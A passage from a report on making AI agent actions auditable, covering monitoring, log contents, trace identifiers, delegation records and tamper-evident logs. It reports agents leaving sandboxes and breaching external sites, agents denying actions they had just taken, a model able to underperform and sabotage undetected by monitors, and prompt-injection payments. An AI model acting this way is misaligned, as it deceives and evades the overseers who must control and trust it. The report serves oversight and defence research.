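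Most of these cases are weaker evidence against live monitoring than they seem, because little of it was in place. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's behaviour monitors were not active in the evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began. AISI had no monitor built to watch its tests as they ran, and Anthropic's monitoring had largely left out evaluations. The police tip is different, because a live monitor that enforced Anthropic's instructions exactly as written could well have allowed it. According to The Pulse of NH, those instructions banned logins, new accounts, personal details, purchases and destructive submissions, but they didn't forbid sending forms.

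### When the harm is already done

Later review can't undo what an agent has done. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file or publishes somebody's medical history, even an excellent investigation can only establish what happened. This is the most serious objection to relying on review, and the answers to it cover only some kinds of harm.

One reason to review conversations later is that faults recur. A fault that appears once a week and goes unnoticed for 72 days will happen about ten times, and finding it then prevents further occurrences. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs (Fortune, 2026) and found three incidents involving six runs. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the search began, as soon as it saw suspicious transcripts. Later review comes too late if a fault's first occurrence does the irreversible damage. It is also less useful when companies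 replace their models every few months, since the fault may have changed by the time anyone finds it.

Review can also lead to repair. Services Australia was strengthening the portal's security within days of reading OpenAI's email, and AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. But repair is less useful the later it comes. The portal's weakness had been open for twelve weeks to anyone else who might find it. Compensation also has limits. Victims on the open internet may not be able to identify a principal that can pay, and compensation can't make a published medical history private again.

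The most convincing argument for later review is that it improves live checks. OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident with its new monitors switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built these monitors after studying the incident, so they were likely to catch it. The September case is a better test because it was new. A model reached the internet from a training run through a badly configured system, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking three minutes later. But this was also an escape from a sandbox, so it gives little evidence of how the monitors would handle a different kind of failure.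 Better live checks also don't help the people whom the first incident harmed.

Finally, principals may take more care if they expect someone to examine the records. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* reports that Australia's government sought advice on whether the breach involved any offences and whether to refer it to the federal police. It is too early to tell whether such threats change how companies run their agents. The prospect of review can also discourage thorough searches, because the company that ran the agents usually searches the transcripts itself, and the more it finds, the more it has to admit. Reuters' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* says that OpenAI discovered some incidents late and in other cases chose not to disclose malicious activity.

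Irreversible harm therefore has to be prevented, by blocking tool calls, requiring a person's approval or limiting what agents can reach. Some critics of monitoring would rely on such limits alone. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits work only against failures someone has predicted, and that monitoring is meant to catch the rest. But if a failure is both unforeseen and irreversible, later review comes too late and a live monitor may not recognise it in time. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend watching agents more closely where more is at stake. The pump buyer could cap what B can pay without approval, and leave the requests for quotes to a later reviewer.

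## What a record must contain

A reviewer who looks into the pump order a month later can use only what somebody's systems kept. To work out what they should keep, Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that the reviewer has to reach, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

Here s is the action under review, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a stated rule, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the evidence from later changes. In the pump order, s is B's payment of $14,000, and c includes the handover in which "at most" became "about". If any of the five parts is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

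Each part corresponds to a condition the system must meet. Nian and colleagues argue that five conditions are enough, and that other candidates either reduce to these or, like privacy, limit how a company may collect evidence. Their argument is informal, and they accept that future kinds of agents might require a sixth condition.

### Scoring the pump order

A slightly fuller version of the order makes the measures easier to follow. Suppose the company requires the manager to approve any purchase above the manager's limit before it is paid for. This time B asks for approval in a pop-up window, and the manager clicks "approve". B then pays from an account that several agents share.

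The scores depend on which actions count as relevant to the company's policies. Nian and colleagues include tool calls, requests to outsiders, approvals and delegations, so the buyer has five relevant actions. Suppose also that a reviewer needs four fields to reconstruct each action: who acted, who received the action, what it contained, and when it happened.

| Action | What the log contains | Fields kept | Chain a reviewer can recover |
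|---|---|---|---|
| A hands the job to B | Both agents and the time, but not the wording | 3 of 4 | A, manager |
| B asks C for a quote | Everything | 4 of 4 | B, A, manager |
| Manager approves $14,000 | Nothing | None | None |
| B accepts C's quote | Everything | 4 of 4 | B, A, manager |
| B pays the supplier | Payee, amount and time, but not which agent paid | 3 of 4 | None |

Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, here 4/5, or 0.8. Record fidelity is the average share of needed fields recorded for each action that appears, here (3/4 + 1 + 1 + 3/4)/4, or 0.875. A company needs to know both, because a log that listed every tool call by name but omitted all the details would score 1 on coverage and close to 0 on fidelity.

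Lifecycle coverage measures context as the share of a task's phases that a reviewer can identify. A phase is a run of consecutive steps of the same kind. The order has four phases (delegation, quoting, approval and purchase), and the log shows three, so the score is 0.75. A companion measure, gap burden, gives the size of what is missing, in steps or in time. Here the gap is one step, but the score would also be 0.75 if the missing phase had a thousand steps. Phases matter most when something fails and the agent tries again. If the payment system had refused $14,000 and B had then paid in two halves, a log of successful calls would show two ordinary payments but not that B had got around a cap.

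The third condition concerns rules, and its measure is the share of the company's rules that a reviewer can settle from the record. Suppose there are four:

- a quote must come before payment;
- money may go only to the supplier whose quote B accepted;
- limits must reach subagents unchanged;
- purchases above the limit need approval.

A reviewer can settle the first two from the log, but it lacks the wording of A's handover and any record of the manager's click, so the score is 0.5. Nian and colleagues restrict this measure to rules that a machine can check, which excludes rules that require a judgement about meaning, such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer".

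Responsibility is measured as the share of actions that a reviewer can trace from the agent that acted back to the principal. Here the share is 3/5, or 0.6, because the approval left no entry and the payment entry doesn't show which agent used the shared account.

Integrity is rated on four levels rather than as a fraction. At level 0, such as in an ordinary database table, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. Level 1 is append-only, level 2 links the entries with hashes so that an edit breaks the chain, and level 3 adds signatures that outsiders can check (see *Keeping the records trustworthy*).

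A system counts as auditable if every score reaches a threshold the deployer has chosen. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on setting the thresholds, and the averages can mislead. For example, fidelity is 0.875 even though one of the two missing fields is the wording that explains the overspend.

A more basic difficulty with coverage is that nobody can calculate it from the log alone, because the denominator includes actions that never reached the log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case in which an agent's signed log contains three external emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The pump buyer would similarly have to compare its log with a bank statement.

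### How one missing field defeats a rule

Nian and colleagues prove that if deciding a rule requires a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable, meaning that a reviewer can establish neither compliance nor violation. The proof is almost immediate, since a decision needs every required field and a reviewer can use only fields that appear in at least one relevant entry.

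To check whether B followed the approval rule, a reviewer needs a record of the amount, the limit, the approval and the order of events. The company's log would be identical if the pop-up had never appeared and B had paid without approval. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the log whether B complied, and logging more quote requests wouldn't change that.

The proposition is slightly too strict if it requires the same fields in every case. A $9,000 order is below the limit, so it complies whether or not the company logs approvals. But the rule exists for orders above the limit, and a reviewer can't tell whether those comply without a record of approval.

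If a company's approval log is complete, a missing entry can also be evidence. In Zhao's case, a firm requires a person's prior approval for each external email with an attachment. For one email, the only confirmation is in the agent's own chat window. The firm's authorisation server, which issues the real approvals, has a complete log with no approval for that email, so the email broke the rule. For another email, the server's log was lost in a storage migration. That email may have been approved, so the right verdict is "undecidable", and the lost log is a separate fault to report.

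Zhao also requires the record of an approval to specify what was approved. In the pump order, an entry containing only "approved" could refer to a different purchase. The entry should include the supplier and the $14,000, and a system outside B's control should write it. No log can show whether the manager read the pop-up before clicking, though.

Approvals are rare in the recorded runs that researchers use to test agent security. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 runs in AgentDojo, 6 of 483 in STAC and 2 of 571 in R-Judge. None of these three public collections had real timestamps, so a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" could not be checked in any of them.

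They then wrote five general rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" and used a program to check the recordings against them. Since AgentDojo contains no approvals, the program flagged every action of a risky type. It did only as well as a list of suspicious keywords would have, catching 70.1 per cent of successful attacks on one model but also flagging 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

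AgentDojo's simulated user sends one message and never gets a chance to approve anything, so adding an approval field wouldn't fix it. Kekatos and colleagues compared AgentDojo with τ-bench, a customer-service test in which agents must ask before changing a booking or an order. In τ-bench, the user gave permission before the change in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs. A company that wants to check approvals therefore has to make its agents stop and ask for approval, and record the answer.

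The same study shows why a record should include where a value came from. In two banking runs, the agent made the same calls to read an inbox, look up past transactions and send money. Only the source of the destination account number differed. It appeared in the transaction history in the harmless run, but only in the text of an email in the attack. When Kekatos and colleagues limited the rule to payments to unfamiliar accounts, it flagged 6 of 25 harmless banking runs instead of 11, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. An attacker could defeat the first version of this narrower rule by planting a line that looked like a directory entry. The fix was to trust an account number only if a lookup made by the agent had returned it.

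### What messages and tool calls each leave out

A record that contains only the agents' messages can mislead reviewers, even though people can read those messages without training, as Huyut (2026) shows in *The Harness Is the Model*. Huyut ran four open-weight models as assistants in a simulated retail bank, with five versions of the harness, the software around the model. Each combination handled 156 cases, for a total of 3,120 short conversations. A program scored every conversation from the actions the agent had executed and found that 287 broke the bank's rules.

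Two model reviewers then compared what the agents had written with what they had done. In 26.1 per cent of the conversations with a violation, both reviewers agreed that the agent had denied the action it had just taken. Typically, a customer asked to withdraw from a loan after the 14-day period had ended, and the agent processed the withdrawal. When the customer then asked for an exception, the agent replied that the period had expired and it could not process the request, which would look like a correct refusal to anyone reading only the conversation.

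The denials may have causes other than deception. The rate was highest, at 41.3 per cent, in a harness where the model wrote its list of actions before its message. In several of those cases, the model corrected its date arithmetic halfway through the message, when the withdrawal was already on the list. The customer's second message was scripted and assumed a refusal, which may have prompted the denial. The models were moderately sized and ran with reasoning off, so the rate may not apply to stronger models. Huyut checked 100 conversations without seeing the reviewers' labels and mostly agreed with them about the denials.

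These agents were writing to customers, but A depends on B's messages in the same way. Huyut recommends reading the action log instead of the conversation. The log would have shown the withdrawals but not the fault in the pump order, which was in the wording of a message.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how much a log of tool calls misses. They recorded every point at which information moves into, out of or within an agent's workspace, such as when the agent reads a web page, saves something to memory or delegates a task. They put faults into 120 of 240 test runs. Tool calls alone were enough to detect 16.7 per cent of the faulty runs, while the full record was enough to detect 98.3 per cent. Neither produced a false alarm. However, Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that occur at the points they record, and they haven't tested the system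 on agents in production. Their result is good evidence that a log of tool calls can miss such faults, but weaker evidence of how many real faults the full record would catch.

For a delegation, they would record the task as the subagent received it, the sources of the information that came with it, the subagent's permissions, and the result it returned. A reviewer of the pump order could then compare A's instruction with the manager's. An automatic check might still miss the change, because "$10,000" appears in both. In the test, simple checks that needed no model caught 91.7 per cent of the faulty runs and missed those in which a paraphrase had dropped a limit. A language model can compare meanings, but it adds cost and can make mistakes.

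A limit can also disappear without any handover. When an agent's working context fills up, the harness often replaces older material with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark in which such summaries kept an average of only 17 per cent of the user's constraints. A might have lost "at most" this way even if it had worked alone, given enough time. To see when that happened, a reviewer would need the text from before and after each summary.

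### How practical such records are

Shah and Kathrotia's entries average 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand of them takes about half a megabyte. They are small because they mostly contain labels, fingerprints of the content and pointers to the full text. The company still has to store that text, and for agents that work by looking at a screen, the screenshots from a thousand steps can take gigabytes. The doubts about whether a bank could afford to log everything therefore apply mainly to content, since an index of what happened costs little to store.

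Nian and colleagues measured the delay that recording adds. Their system, Aegis, intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and checks it before it runs. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed entry in every case. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible when a model takes a second or more to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent).

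The delay is the most convincing of these results. Forty-eight attacks that the researchers selected can't establish a detection rate for attacks in general. Flagging 1.2 per cent of harmless calls would also cause many interruptions in a busy company. If a hundred agents each made 200 calls a day, about 240 harmless calls would be flagged daily. Aegis is also more reliable at recording which agent made a call than at recording who delegated the task to that agent, and a review of agent conversations needs both.

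To show that current systems fall short, Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects with another of their tools. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. This is only indirect evidence about auditability, because a project can log every action or none regardless of how many such flaws it has. Some findings may also be false alarms. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives.

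All of this evidence comes from the researchers' own tools, and they haven't yet fully audited a deployed system. Their experiments on recovering information without logs are in *Finding which agent caused an outcome*.

For companies that want to start now, they propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure to publish with an agent system. It answers six questions: which actions the system records, which phases the record covers, which rules a machine can check, how much of the responsibility chain the record preserves, what protects the entries from changes, and what happens if logs go missing. Aegis, for example, has no built-in way to recover if logs go missing. The pump buyer's card would have to state that approvals are not recorded, which would be useful to learn before the first disputed order. Someone still has to check that a system records what its card describes.

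### Whether to keep the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If B wrote "the budget is approximate, so $14,000 may be acceptable", a reviewer would know to check A's handover. Without that sentence, it would be harder to tell whether B misunderstood the limit or ignored it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, argues that a model's reasoning can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave, because training rewards the final answer and usually puts no direct pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and final outputs.

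However, a company can't always get this text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Google's API returns a signed token in place of the text. Anthropic has a mode that returns the full reasoning. If two companies' agents use different providers, a reviewer may have the full reasoning for one agent and only a summary, or nothing, for the other.

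The text may also be a poor guide to what produced the action. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents play poker in a simulator that could work out the correct move. The agents almost always carried out the decision they had stated, with a mismatch of 0.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Their decisions followed less reliably from their reasoning. In about a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could interpret, the agent estimated the inputs correctly but then reached a conclusion that contradicted the rule it had just restated.

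Access to a model's reasoning does not guarantee that a reviewer will spot a problem. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports tests on three open-weight models. In a task about security flaws, a monitor that had the correct answer did no better than one that always guessed the most common result. In a task where a hint from an authority could sway the model, a monitor could detect when the answer had changed, even though seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Reasoning can therefore help with detection without reliably explaining the cause.

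Records of an agent's reasoning may be becoming less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a more efficient design in which part of the reasoning never appears in ordinary language, so even a complete transcript would omit it.

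Collected reasoning can also become less useful if companies penalise a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, because the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI says that, for this reason, it aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on this text.

An agent's reasoning is still worth keeping where the provider makes it available, but access should be tighter than for the action log because the reasoning may repeat anything private that the agent has read. A sentence in which B plans to exceed the limit is a strong lead, which the reviewer can check against the payment and the approval log. The absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence that B had no such plan.

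## Joining records across agents and organisations

Even if every agent in the pump order kept the records described above, a reviewer would still have to work out which entries in four transcripts from three firms belong to the same purchase. Engineers faced a similar problem with ordinary web services, where one click on a shopping site can set off requests to dozens of programs. They solved it by giving each task an identifier and passing it along with every message.

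### How a trace identifier works

When the manager's order arrives, the buyer's software creates a long random number called the trace identifier, and a shorter number to identify its own record of the order. When A hands the job to B, A's software attaches the trace identifier and the identifier of A's handover record to the message. B's software copies the trace identifier into each record it makes and enters A's record as the parent. It then creates identifiers for its own records and attaches those identifiers to the messages that B sends. A reviewer can later collect every record with the same trace identifier and use the parent entries to arrange them as a tree.

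W3C Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, sets the format for trace identifiers in web requests. A header holds 32 hexadecimal characters identifying the trace, 16 identifying the parent record, and a flag that shows whether the sender may have kept its own record. The identifiers are long enough that firms can generate them at random without first agreeing on a list.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for what the records contain. Its conventions for AI cover operations such as invoking an agent and running a tool, with fields for the agent and the conversation. Including the text of messages is optional because it may be sensitive. A company that leaves the text out can see that one agent handed a task to another, but not that the wording changed from "at most" to "about".

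These tools were built to find slow or broken services, and companies often keep only a sample of traces to save storage. If the buyer, supplier and shipping firm each independently kept a random tenth, only one order in a thousand would have records from all three. The flag in the header lets them keep the same tenth, but nine in ten disputed orders would still have no trace.

### The pump order as a tree

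The table below lists the main steps of the order, with each request and its reply as one record. T1, T2 and T3 are trace identifiers.

| Record | Step | Kept by | Parent | Trace if C passes on T1 | Trace if C starts afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager instructs A | Buyer | None | T1 | T1 |
| 2 | A hands the job to B | Buyer | 1 | T1 | T1 |
| 3 | B requests a quote | Buyer | 2 | T1 | T1 |
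| 4 | C prepares the quote | Supplier | 3 | T1 | T2 |
| 5 | C requests a delivery price | Supplier | 4 | T1 | T2 |
| 6 | D prices the delivery | Shipping firm | 5 | T1 | T2 |
| 7 | B accepts the quote | Buyer | 2 | T1 | T1 |
| 8 | C takes the order | Supplier | 7 | T1 | T3 |
| 9 | B pays | Buyer | 2 | T1 | T1 |

If C passes on the identifier it receives, all nine records form one tree. The manager's instruction is at the root, and B's three actions branch off from A's handover. C's request branches off from B's request, and D's price branches off from C's request.

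Now suppose C's software creates a new identifier for every outside request. Records 4 and 8 lose the links to their parent records, and one purchase becomes three separate traces. A search for T1 gives the buyer five records, none of which shows that a shipping firm was involved. The supplier can't tell from its identifiers that the quote and the order belong together.

C's behaviour may be good security practice. The W3C standard allows a system at the entrance to a private network to discard incoming identifiers, so that outsiders can't interfere with the tracing inside. C could preserve the connection by storing T1 beside T2, or by sending T2 back to B with the quote. OpenTelemetry has a type of link that points to a record in another trace, which C could use to store the connection. If neither firm keeps the pair of identifiers, the reviewer has to match records by time, amount or order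 number. This would probably work for a single $14,000 pump order, but much less reliably for a supplier that issues thousands of similar quotes a day.

Links between records can also be lost within a single company. If agent A leaves its instructions in a shared file, there is no request, and so no header to link the records. A tree also can't fully represent what happened when agent B combines the work of two subagents, because the resulting record has two causes but only one parent field.

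### What MCP and A2A carry

Many agents communicate through two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced, connects agents to each other.

In the 2025 versions of MCP, a request has an identifier that matches it to its reply, and a field for extra information where a developer can put the trace identifier. For permissions, MCP relies on OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access to an account without the owner's password. A tool server must not pass the access token it receives to another service. This prevents one service from misusing permission meant for another, but it also means that if B pays through a tool server, the bank may see only the server's own credential.

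In A2A, the agent that receives a task creates an identifier for it. B and C would therefore share an identifier for the purchase and could use it to match their records. C and D would share a different one for the delivery price, so task identifiers link the records of neighbouring agents but not those of the whole chain. A2A messages can also carry extra information, but the protocol is designed to let agents keep their reasoning, memory and tools private.

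Developers can therefore send trace identifiers through both protocols, but neither required them to state who had authorised the original task or what limits that person had set.

### Who authorised what

Suppose C passes on T1 and all nine records join up. The reviewer can then see that B's payment followed A's handover, but not whether the manager allowed A to delegate the purchase or whether B had authority to spend $14,000.

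*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping a graph of who passed authority to whom separate from a graph of where information came from and where it could flow. In the pump order, authority runs from the manager to A and then B, while the price runs from D to C and then B. C and D influenced the purchase without acting on the manager's behalf. If C had written that "the manager has raised the limit to $15,000", the trace would show only that B received the message before it paid. A reviewer would need the delegation chain to see that C had no authority to change the limit.

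The delegation chain also has to include the limits at each step. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, recommends that each step only be able to narrow the authority it passes on. For instance, A could give B a limit of $8,000 but not $12,000. Existing access tokens usually list a fixed set of permissions, and an outside firm often can't check for itself that nobody has widened them. The problem is harder when B contacts C, because C has to judge an authorisation that the buyer's systems issued, usually without a prior agreement between the firms on how to do so.

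A has to pass the limit in a separate field as well as in its message, because a program can't reliably compare a payment of $8,000 with "about $10,000". Even if no subagent has more authority than A, their combined spending can exceed A's limit. If A gave five subagents $10,000 each, together they could spend $50,000.

Authority can also change while agents are working. Reid and colleagues describe a procurement agent that is allowed to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A record of the original delegation would make this deal look authorised. To find the fault, a reviewer needs to know when the limit changed and when the agent last checked it.

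### Tying an agent to someone accountable

A delegation record that names "the purchasing agent" is of little use if the company runs 40 copies of it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes identifiers for individual agents, and identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company with a legal identity. A reviewer could then tell which copy paid the supplier and who is responsible for it.

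In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, also from 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed a way to add the missing authorisation. They extend OAuth and a related login standard with three tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do. They also suggest translating permissions written in ordinary language into rules that a program can enforce. If the buyer used such a system, the manager's "at most $10,000" could become a number in the delegation token before A paraphrased anything, though someone would still have to check the translation.

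Inside a single company, Reid and colleagues consider these problems solvable with mature standards. They describe three ways in which a reviewer can identify the agent at fault but not its principal:

- several principals share the account through which the agent acted;
- the agent serves many people, and nobody recorded whose task it was doing;
- the company's identity system never linked the agent to an owner.

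To prevent this, they recommend giving each agent instance its own lasting identifier and a named owner, and not letting agents use an employee's login.

Few companies appear to have done this everywhere. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, for Strata Identity, 28 per cent of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Strata sells identity software, so it benefits from publicising the problem, and the organisations assessed themselves. The figure also concerns a simpler task, because a company may be able to trace B's payment to the manager but be unable to join its records with the supplier's.

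Surapani and colleagues reached a similar view after reviewing 89 sources. They found that few documented deployments could reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

### The IETF proposal

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) try to combine traces with delegation records. In their design, each participant records its own part of a task and passes on the context others need to join the records. The latest version, dated September 7, is the pair's own draft, not an IETF standard. It sets out roles and record types but leaves the exact formats to later work.

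The design has four types of record. For the pump order, they would contain roughly the following:

| Record type | Content in the pump order |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The manager's wording, any approval, and the messages between agents |
| Delegation | A's transfer of authority to B, with its scope and limits |
| Authorisation transition | Any later change to what B may do, and who made it |
| Action | B's payment, recorded where it took effect |

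The payment service would write the action record from the request it received, so the record wouldn't depend on B's account.

To make these records easy to join, agents would pass along an audit context with each request. Like W3C Trace Context, it contains a trace identifier and parent record. It also includes the acting agent, the party it acts for, the delegation chain and the current state of the agent's authority. Developers could put the context in web headers or inside an access token. Kühlewind and Birkholz see the W3C standard as a possible starting point, but answering the buyer's question would require the fields they add.

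Their sample delegation record lets a subagent send email until a certain time. A record for the pump order would need a spending limit, and the format has a place for such constraints. But the limit would help only if A's software copied the number from the manager's authorisation. If A filled in the field from its own paraphrase, the record would contain the same mistake.

The design also has two optional safeguards, which a deployment can use separately or together. Attestation provides evidence of which software produced a record and how it was configured at the time. An independent transparency log issues a receipt showing that the record existed in that form when someone registered it (see *Keeping the records trustworthy*).

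Kühlewind and Birkholz want the service that stores the records to be independent of the agents, because an agent's own log isn't strong proof to an outsider by itself. They also allow a simpler arrangement, in which each agent has its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This would suit the pump order quite well, since the buyer would already hold C's record of the quote when a dispute began. However, it requires more trust in each firm, and the buyer wouldn't get D's record unless C forwarded it.

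Better formats won't close some gaps. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude. Sweeney (2026), an engineer replying to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on a more everyday problem, delegation chains in which one step uses cookies or an API key instead of OAuth. An API key may identify only a company account, so a chain could be complete up to that step and then no longer show the principal.

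### A declined working group and a rival format

In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group to turn the design into standards. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request, which was for up to two hours of discussion with about 100 participants. The group would have defined common records and ways of passing audit context between organisations.

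The IETF marked Kühlewind's request "declined" on July 6, 2026, without giving a reason in the public history. Its *BOF Requests* page for June lists approved sessions on other agent topics, including discovery, secure collaboration and communication protocols. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, participants in the protocol session strongly supported forming a working group but didn't support its proposed scope. By October, a charter for a group on agent discovery was under external review.

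This suggests that agents may get standard ways to find each other before standard ways to account for what they did together. But the refusal may not be final, since the IETF had also declined an earlier request on secure collaboration before approving the session. Kühlewind and Birkholz published their latest draft two months after the AUDIT decision.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) starts from the individual agent's log. The draft specifies 12 fields for every record, including the time, the agent and its version, the session, the type of action and its outcome. A company could implement much of this without waiting for its suppliers.

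The two drafts use the word "parent" differently. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's examples, an action's parent is the event that led to it, which can be in another participant's records. In Sharif's format, an action's parent is the record immediately before it in the same session. If B checked the weather between receiving the quote and paying, the weather check would be the payment's parent. This link helps reviewers detect a missing or altered entry, because each record also contains a fingerprint of the one before, but it doesn't show why B paid. To connect A's session with B's, a reviewer would have to use the contents of the handover entry.

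Sharif is stricter about timing. If a policy check blocks a decision or delegation, the agent's system must write the record before the action would have run. The record must also show whether it was written before, during or after the action. Otherwise, a company could add a log entry after a payment and present it as evidence that a check came first. The stated timing can still be false, so the rule works best when a program other than the agent writes the log. Sharif requires records to identify any such program.

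The formats could be used together. Sharif's would give B's company an ordered log of B's session, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit context would connect that log to the other parties' logs. For the overspend, the connection to A's log matters more, because the manager's exact limit never reached B.

### When each organisation holds a fragment

With shared identifiers, a reviewer can tell that a record exists and who probably has it, but the holder may still refuse to hand it over. The supplier in the pump order has a reason to keep D's message private, because if the buyer learns that delivery cost $2,000, it can work out how much C charged for the pumps and whether C added a margin to the delivery. The records might also contain other customers' data or evidence that the supplier was at fault.

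Even the identifiers can leak information. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that an audit context passed to another company can reveal who took part earlier in a task, roughly how large the task was and how it was organised. For example, a supplier that sees six subagents comparing quotes may infer that the buyer is in a hurry or that the order is important.

One of their remedies is to replace the delegation chain at the company boundary with an opaque code that only the originating company can translate back. This keeps the buyer's internal structure private, but an outside reviewer who finds the code in C's log has to ask the buyer what it stands for. They also suggest encrypting identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them, which removes the need to ask the buyer but requires the firms to agree on an auditor.

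Both drafts can replace sensitive text with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from it. If D later discloses its message, an auditor can check the text by recomputing the hash, but D can still refuse to disclose it. A hash also protects short, predictable text poorly. If the buyer knows that D's reply always has the form "delivery price: $2,000", it can compute the hash for every whole-dollar amount up to $100,000 in well under a second and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this.

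Reid and colleagues set out what organisations can do about these problems in each of the three settings. Their analysis, dated August 10, 2026, doesn't commit the Australian government to a course of action.

| Setting | Main controls for joining records | Who can put them in place |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Log every action and handover, with an identifier for each agent instance and a named owner | The organisation itself |
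| Organisations under shared rules | Each signs its own part of the record, with a common identity system and a shared tamper-evident log | The participants together, or the marketplace operator |
| Open internet | Agents carry voluntary credentials that others can check | Whoever chooses to adopt the same standards |

Under shared rules, a signature makes it harder for a supplier to disown its record later, but it doesn't prove that the record was true when the supplier signed it. Both firms could also hand over complete, correctly linked logs and still disagree because they use a word differently. C might record an order as "delivered" when the pumps leave the warehouse, while B takes the word to mean that they have arrived. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend agreeing on what important words mean, and having both agents confirm the terms of a deal in a structured form before committing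 to it. That confirmation would have given the buyer another chance to compare $14,000 with the manager's limit.

On the open internet, technical standards for checkable credentials already exist, but no issuer is widely trusted yet. Reid and colleagues compare the situation with website encryption, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. An issuer for agents would also need a way to cancel credentials. Current systems mostly let them expire quickly instead, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

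Consumers are likely to have the least access to other parties' records. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's example, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the customer ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The customer may need records from all three agents to know which company to ask for a refund, but has little power to demand them. Legal rights to inspect records could help (see *Who must keep records and who may inspect them*).

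The pump buyer has more leverage, at least before it places the order. It can require suppliers to keep its trace identifier, preserve their records for an agreed period and give them to a named auditor in a dispute. It could also insist on an itemised quote, so the delivery charge is in its own files from the start.

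## Keeping the records trustworthy

A supplier that has promised to hand over its records in a dispute can still edit them first, and so can the buyer. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven agent-tracing tools in June 2026 and found none whose storage would reveal such a change.

Anyone who checks a tamper-evident log can detect edits, though the log doesn't prevent them. The methods are much older than AI agents. Haber and Stornetta introduced the basic idea, linking records by their hashes, as a way of dating documents. Recent systems mostly combine existing methods and apply them to agents.

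### A hash chain for the pump order

Suppose the buyer keeps one log for A and B. For each entry, a program computes a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, and copies it into the next entry. If H is the hash function and eₙ is the whole of entry n, including the fingerprint copied into it, then entry n contains H(eₙ₋₁). The fingerprints below are invented and have four characters, while real ones usually have 64.

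| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B: buy 100 pumps, about $10,000 | None | 3fa1 |
| 2 | B to C: quote of $14,000 accepted | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
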